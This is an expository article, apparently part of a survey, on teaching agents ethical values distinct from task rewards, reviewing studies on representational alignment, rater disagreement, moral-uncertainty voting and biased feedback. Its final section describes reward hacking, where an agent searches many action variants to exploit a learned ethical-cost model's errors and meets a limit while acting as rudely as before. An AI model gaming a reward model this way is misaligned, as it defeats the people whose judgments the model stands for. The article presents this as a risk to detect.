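Separating the models' parameters does not supply cases in which the ethical value and the task differ. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a separate change to a language model's parameters for each value and penalize statistical dependence between the changes, so that training for one value does not undo training for another. They report better trade-offs between values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. But if every harmful example in the data were also unhelpful,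 two independent sets of parameters could still learn the same distinction.

### Which actions count as similar

When the labels fit two explanations, a model's predictions for new cases depend on what it treats as similar. Suppose a person rates the morality of cutting in with a spill at 10 out of 100 and asking without one at 80. A simple way to predict the rating of a new action is kernel regression:

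$$\hat y = k^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ holds the known ratings, $k$ the new action's similarity to each rated action, and $K$ the similarities among the rated actions. If the two rated actions have zero similarity to each other, the prediction is the sum of their ratings, each multiplied by the new action's similarity to that action. A model that groups trips by how the robot treats the queue might give cutting in without a spill a similarity of 0.8 to the first action and 0.2 to the second, and predict 8 + 16 = 24. A model that groups trips by what happens to the drink might reverse the similarities and predict 2 + 64 = 66.

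In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested how much this matters with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers then built 20 learning agents, each using similarity scores from a different language model. Each agent could learn how moral the actions were but could not change which ones it treated as similar.

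The agent trained on 25 of the 50 actions. For 1,000 steps, it chose from ten of these, selected at random, and received roughly the chosen action's average morality rating as its reward. The researchers then stopped the learning and had it choose among the other 25. They compared each agent's performance with its *representational alignment*, the correlation between its similarity scores and people's.

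Agents with more humanlike similarities earned higher morality ratings. The correlation was 0.36 during training and 0.63 on the new actions. The latter rose to 0.77, as the researchers' theory had predicted, when they measured alignment using only the similarities between trained and new actions. Better-aligned agents also made fewer choices rated below 50 on the new actions (correlation −0.69).

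During training, however, the agents chose immoral actions slightly more often. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions scored just below 50 and that the agents took far fewer severely immoral ones. An agent that used people's own similarity ratings averaged 71.3 on the new actions and chose a bad one about 18 times in 1,000. An agent that used similarities based on description length averaged 51.6 and chose a bad one 438 times in 1,000.

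The ratings came from English-speaking people in the United States, and the agent had no task other than earning them. The experiment shows that an agent can generalize moral feedback to unfamiliar actions if it sorts actions much as people do. It doesn't test whether the agent could distinguish that feedback from a competing task reward. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other standards, including honesty, fairness and popularity, but trained a new agent for each.

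### Tests of a distinct value

To show that an agent has learned an ethical value distinct from its task, an experimenter has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

One test is to give the café robot a new task under the same norm. The experimenter freezes its ethical function and sends it for napkins, with a new task reward and no new ethical labels. The robot still won't cut in if it learned to respect the queue, but since napkins can't spill, it will cut in if it learned to detect spills instead.

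Suppose staff open a priority lane where the robot may go straight to the front. The robot needs new ethical labels, but its effectiveness scores of 9, 6 and 4 should not change because the task is the same. Once the ethical penalty for cutting in falls to 0, the robot should use the lane at once. A robot that stored only the combined scores of 3, 4.5 and 4 would have to relearn that going to the front is quick.

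The experimenter records equal numbers of trips in which the robot cuts into the queue with a spill, cuts in without one, asks with a spill, and asks without one. Because spills are then uncorrelated with cutting in, a spill detector mislabels half the trips, while a model of queue manners can label all of them correctly. People should label these trips too, since the test assumes that their objections don't depend on whether there is a spill.

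Each test should include a comparison robot that has a single score and receives the same number of human judgments. Several studies have run something close to one of these tests.

| Test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New task, same norm | Hendrycks and colleagues used a filter trained on everyday moral judgments in 25 text games | The filter reduced immoral behaviour |
| New task, same norm | Peschl and colleagues kept the learned norms and changed the priorities among tasks | The agent broke more vases when deliveries had more weight |
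| Same task, new norm | Alkoby and colleagues taught two social codes in one game | The researchers did not switch codes after training |
| Same task, new norm | Shi and colleagues gave HuMAL feedback reflecting different people's values | The agent could adapt to them |
| Uncorrelated cases | Shen and colleagues used pairs in which the more helpful reply was always the less honest one | The separate heads remained very similar |

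The text games are the clearest example of a norm carried to new tasks, because the filter had learned its judgments outside the games. But it learned them from written examples, not from people's reactions to the agent's conduct. In the pairs comparing helpfulness and honesty, the more helpful reply was always the less honest one, so a model could have predicted every honesty label by reversing the helpfulness label. This confounds the two values as much as if the labels had always agreed. A stronger version would add an equal number of pairs in which one reply was both more helpful and more honest.

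## Whose ethics does the agent learn?

An ethical value that is distinct from the task still reflects somebody's judgment, and what one teacher approves of, what a group agrees on and what is right can all differ. A regular who is late for work may mark it as acceptable for the café robot to cut in line for her, while a survey of everyone in the café might show that most of them object. Even if everyone approved of serving strangers last, it would still be unfair to strangers. An ethical channel directly records only what its teachers approve of. With feedback from enough people, a designer can also estimate what the group agrees on. To claim that the robot has learned what is right, the designer needs a reason to think that these people's approval is good evidence of it.

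### Two raters and a utilitarian codebook

When a self-driving car can no longer brake in time, it can keep going or swerve. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained an agent to make this choice in 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Forty numbers describe each scenario, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each possible path. The study used human judgment in three ways:

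- A written codebook gave the correct action under each of two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was to hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping going in 60 and swerving right in 40.
- Two graders applied the codebook to the scenarios, to find out whether its rules were clear. Nobody asked them whether they agreed with the rules.
- Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one.

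The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons. Its score made up 70% of the agent's reward, and a basic safety reward made up the rest. After two million training steps, the agent took the codebook's utilitarian action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. By comparison, always swerving left would have been correct in half of the full set. When the researchers trained the agent directly on a shaped reward from the environment instead of human preferences, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

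These two figures are not quite comparable, because the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. It can't be the score from one pass through the 40 test scenarios, since each scenario counts for 2.5 points and 90.3 is not a multiple of 2.5. The gap is still wide enough to show that an agent could learn the utilitarian rule from a suitable reward.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent learned its raters' ethics instead of the codebook's. They report that in about half the scenarios it chose self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties, a choice the raters had rewarded. They connect this with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than harm done by failing to act. On this reading, the agent learned well from its raters but was evaluated against a standard they didn't share.

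The agent's choices fit this explanation poorly. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, and neither self-sacrifice nor a preference for inaction gives an obvious reason to swerve right but never left. The codebook's labels are also based only on pedestrians, so the choices of a car that sacrificed its own passengers to spare pedestrians would usually match them.

As a control, the researchers trained an agent on a Kantian rule, which in their codebook always means continuing. The agent learned the rule, which they take as evidence that the training system worked. But an agent that can learn to give the same answer every time may still be unable to learn from comparisons when the right answer depends on the scenario. A better control would use a program to answer the comparisons according to the utilitarian codebook. If accuracy then rose towards 90%, the raters' preferences would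 explain the low score. If it stayed near 42.5%, the problem would be in the reward model or the training.

The study had only two raters, so it can't separate common moral intuitions from personal quirks. Mbrice and colleagues claim only to have found what these two people preferred. Having so few raters also makes it more likely that the reward model overfitted to accidental features of their answers. Each scenario ends after one decision, so the agent could not have learned to slow down earlier and avoid the dilemma.

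### What people mean by "respectful"

People who use the same word for a value may apply it differently. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to teach a system what they meant by "respectful". The participants watched an agent move around a small grid of apples and garbage, divided into four orchards with one owner each. The agent earned rewards only for picking apples, so its task gave it no incentive to stay out of other owners' orchards or to clear up garbage.

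Each person taught the system through a conversation with a language model, GPT-3.5:

1. The system sorts recorded episodes into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the person a typical episode from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and why.
2. The language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she might consider. She replies, and can revise her earlier answers.
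3. The system asks her about the episode it is least sure of. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.6 in one episode and 0.9 in another, it asks about the first.
4. The language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to label new episodes.

Afterwards, everyone labelled the same 50 episodes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found 12 features in people's explanations. One person considered only whether the agents stayed in their own orchards, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set.

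In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to harm. They agreed more, with a kappa of 0.460. The table shows how often each model predicted a person's labels. The apple-picking scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What it learned from | Apple picking | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
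| Language model with reflection | One person's conversation about four to six examples | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | One person's comments on four to six examples | 59% | 53% |
| Personal neural network | 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Shared neural network | 30 labels from each person | 48% | 77% |

For apple picking, the reflective model did 20 points better than the shared network, but only part of this gain comes from treating people as individuals. The personal network did 11 points better than the shared one, which is the same kind of network. The two language models differ mainly in the reflective conversation, which added 9 points.

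Disagreement alone doesn't explain why the shared network did no better than guessing. People agreed more than chance would predict, so a model that learned the majority's view should have scored above 50%. Because everyone labelled the same episodes, pooling their labels gave the network more opinions about the same behaviour but no new behaviour. In the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, the shared network nearly matched the personal ones. When the networks took images of the dilemmas as input, the shared network scored 77%, against 67% for the personal ones.

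Several participants also began with simple ideas about boundaries and revised them during the conversation, after Blair and colleagues' system suggested other features. This may have helped them work out what they valued. But they labelled the 50 episodes after the conversation, so the reflective model may have done better partly because the conversation had influenced the labels it was predicting. A café robot trained this way would learn an ethics that its customers and a language model had worked out together.

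### Combining people and theories that disagree

A personal assistant can follow its owner's definition of respect, but the café robot's conduct affects several people at once, so someone has to decide how to combine their definitions. Grouping people by how they weigh their values, as SVSL-P does, leaves fewer definitions, but someone still has to decide how to combine them.

Suppose the customer rates cutting in at 10 and asking to go first at 6, while the person at the front of the queue rates them at 1 and 4. If the robot chooses the action with the highest average rating, it cuts in, because 5.5 is higher than 5. If it instead chooses the action with the highest minimum rating, it asks, because 4 is higher than 1. Both rules assume that a point means the same to both people. If the customer had expressed the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, her ratings would have dominated the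 average.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) study the same problem for moral theories. Their agent has a *credence* in each theory, the probability that the theory is correct, and must act without knowing which one is. They test it on trolley problems. In one version, a runaway trolley will hit ten people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track.

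A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. A deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing someone as especially bad. Each standardized score is the theory's original score minus its average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. The last column uses a credence of 50% in each theory.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, standardized | Deontological, standardized | Combined |
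|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Averaging the original scores gives −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. Multiplying every deontological score by 10 keeps that theory's ranking of the actions and the relative gaps between them, but the averages become −20.5, −6 and −5, so the agent does nothing. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the theories' scores are scaled, and nobody has a principled way to set that scale.

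Standardizing removes this dependence, since multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10. Ecoffet and Lehman call the resulting rule *variance voting*:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i$ is the theory's long-run score for an action, and $\mu_i$ is its average score over the available actions. In training, $\sigma_i$ reflects the spread of scores across all the states the agent meets, but the table uses only this decision. With these numbers, the agent pushes the man if its credence in deontology is below about 12%, does nothing if it is above about 77%, and diverts the trolley in between.

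*Nash voting* is an alternative that gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over an episode. The credences determine how much each theory's votes count. Each theory has a separate learner, which spends the budget to get the best results for that theory. If there is only one decision, each learner spends its whole budget on the action that is best under its theory, so the theory with the higher credence wins. The agent then pushes the man or does nothing, and never chooses the compromise.

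Variance voting has a different flaw, which appears when the agent is given a fourth action that would cause a disaster, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Both theories rank this action last, so adding it shouldn't change the agent's choice. But it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between two victims and ten almost disappears, and at equal credences the agent switches from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman trace such problems to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule can't always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything.

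The same rule could combine ethical costs from several teachers. It would stop a customer from gaining influence by calling every annoyance a 10. But it would also give someone who faces serious harm no more influence than someone who is mildly irritated, because it treats every difference in the scale of their costs as a difference in units. The designer still has to choose the credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing on her own beliefs or on a survey of the people concerned.

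### When most teachers share a bias

Voting gives everyone a say, including people whose feedback is careless or self-serving. If eight of the café's ten raters mark cutting in as acceptable because they want quick service, averaging more of their answers won't correct the result. Ghasemi and Crowley prove in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that when biased feedback favours the wrong action, an agent that learns to maximize it falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows in proportion to time.

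They propose to judge the sources of feedback by occasional checks against facts that don't depend on opinion, which they call *axioms*. The agent keeps a trust weight $w_m$ for each evaluator $m$ and does the following:

1. It acts, and every evaluator scores the action.
2. Some of the time, it also obtains a score $z$ from an axiom, such as a safety rule.
3. It reduces each evaluator's weight according to how far her score $y_m$ is from $z$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1:
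$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\,e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$
4. It learns from the weighted average of the scores.

In one test, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, with a true reward of −50, and candy, with a true reward of −0.1. Biased evaluators score the lava at −1 and the candy at +10. If eight of ten evaluators are biased and the rest are accurate, the candy's average score is 7.98. Suppose the agent steps into the lava and checks the axiom, which gives −50. With $\eta$ at 0.5, each biased evaluator's weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{24.5}$, or about 40 billion. The candy's score then falls to −0.1, although no axiom covers candy.

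When 80% of the evaluators were biased, the method recovered good behaviour in this grid, in a simulated hopping robot and in a simpler choice among ten options. Taking the median score failed in the grid. Dawid-Skene, a standard way to estimate raters' reliability from how well they agree, failed in the ten-option task. It worked well when only 20% of the evaluators were biased, but failed when most were.

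These results depend on strong assumptions. At least one evaluator must be truthful, and truthful evaluators must match the axioms better than biased ones. The proof that biased evaluators lose their influence also assumes that the axiom is correct on average. Even then, a biased evaluator can keep her influence if her bias is at most twice the noise in the check. If that noise were 0.5 points of ethical cost, customers could lower the cost of cutting in from 2 to 1, enough to satisfy a limit of 1.

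All the evaluators were programs, and the researchers wrote the axioms by hand. For the hopping robot, they list the true reward as the signal used for the checks, so the agent already had access to what it was supposed to recover.

Ethical feedback makes the assumptions harder to meet. A sensor can confirm that the robot hit somebody, but not that cutting in was rude. The robot would therefore keep treating regulars who report collisions accurately as reliable, even though they could still be approving of queue-jumping. The method also treats disagreement as a sign that some sources are unreliable. Blair and colleagues' participants disagreed about respect without any of them lying, and an axiom taken from one person's definition would have excluded the others' definitions.

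### Approval and rightness

Alkoby and colleagues do not need such a standard, because their agent learns its team's norms without judging them. They argue that norms differ between cultures and change over time, so the people on the team can teach them better than a fixed list could. This is a good reason to teach an agent queueing customs through feedback. If people in a café expect parents with small children to go first, following that custom is usually considerate, partly because the people there agree on it.

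Agreement carries less weight when the people harmed have no part in it. If the staff and regulars all approve of serving strangers last, the robot will learn to do that, and this would count as success under STAR even though the strangers may leave without ever pressing a button.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that researchers usually let people train an agent without asking whether the feedback is suitable for teaching morality. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what standards of conduct have in common and how they differ. An action can be legally right and in a person's own interest but morally wrong. A customer might press "unacceptable" because the robot broke a house rule, embarrassed her or wronged somebody, but the button records the same signal in each case.

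Knoks and Slavkovik argue that moral terms apply to an agent's behaviour only if a separate reward function represents morality. By this standard, the term "moral" does not apply to Noothigattu and colleagues' constrained Pac-Man policy, because its reward mixes winning with sparing ghosts. An ethical channel with its own reward function would avoid this problem. But Abel and colleagues' version of *Cake or Death* has such a function, and in one of its two possible states that function makes killing people right. Knoks and Slavkovik call the underlying moral theory "very odd". A separate function makes it clear which standard an agent follows, but does not show that the standard is correct.

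The difference matters when someone asks the robot to justify itself. Knoks and Slavkovik separate the question of why an action is right from why a particular fact counts in its favour. If asked why it should not cut in, a robot that learned from reasons could answer that other people were there before it. To explain why that matters, it would need an ethical principle, such as that everyone's time counts equally. The robot could not answer either question by saying that most customers pressed the button. Their button presses are evidence that there may be a reason, and the value of that evidence depends on who pressed the button and what they knew.

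Alkoby and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer could add global norms by restricting the agent's actions. The robot could then learn local customs within limits that no team can remove, such as a ban on discriminating against strangers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, also recommend combining explicit principles with learning, because learned values adapt better than fixed rules but come without guarantees. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they are hard to define for every situation and can contradict each other. Tennant and colleagues leave open who should choose the principles. The designer of an agent that doesn't judge its team must therefore make some of those judgments herself, and should at least collect feedback from the people it affects.

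### When the score stops tracking the judgments

Even after people settle whose judgments count, an agent can exploit mistakes in the model trained on those judgments, as agents did with the Blocker in Road Runner. Tennant and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking among the risks of learning morality from feedback alone.

Suppose people would give every way of cutting in an ethical cost of 2, and the robot may take any action with a predicted cost of at most 0.5. It can vary its path, its speed and what it says. The model's predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. As the robot tries more variations, the lowest prediction it finds falls:

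| Variations tried | Lowest predicted cost, on average | Cost people would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 2 |

After 1,000 tries, the robot will probably have found a way of cutting in that meets the limit but is as rude as the others. Its search has led it to the actions that the model misjudges most, even though the model is no less accurate overall than before.

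Mbrice and colleagues plotted a divergence of this kind while training their driving agent. The reward model's score levelled off at a high value, while the agent's utility under the codebook kept falling. They attribute this to overfitting, although they had already tried to limit overfitting by updating the reward model every 50 training rounds instead of every 10. Overfitting to noise is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the model had faithfully learned what the raters wanted.

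The plot can't show which explanation is right, because it compares the learned score with the codebook and not with the raters' own judgments. The researchers could have checked by showing the raters what the finished agent did. If the raters approved, the score still matched their ethics, and it was the raters who disagreed with the codebook. If they objected, the agent's behavior conflicted with the raters' ethics as well as the codebook.

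A designer can run the same check during training by asking people to judge a random sample of the robot's latest actions. If the model predicts a cost of 0.38 for an action and people give it a 2, she should pause the robot's training, add their answers to the data and retrain the model before resuming.
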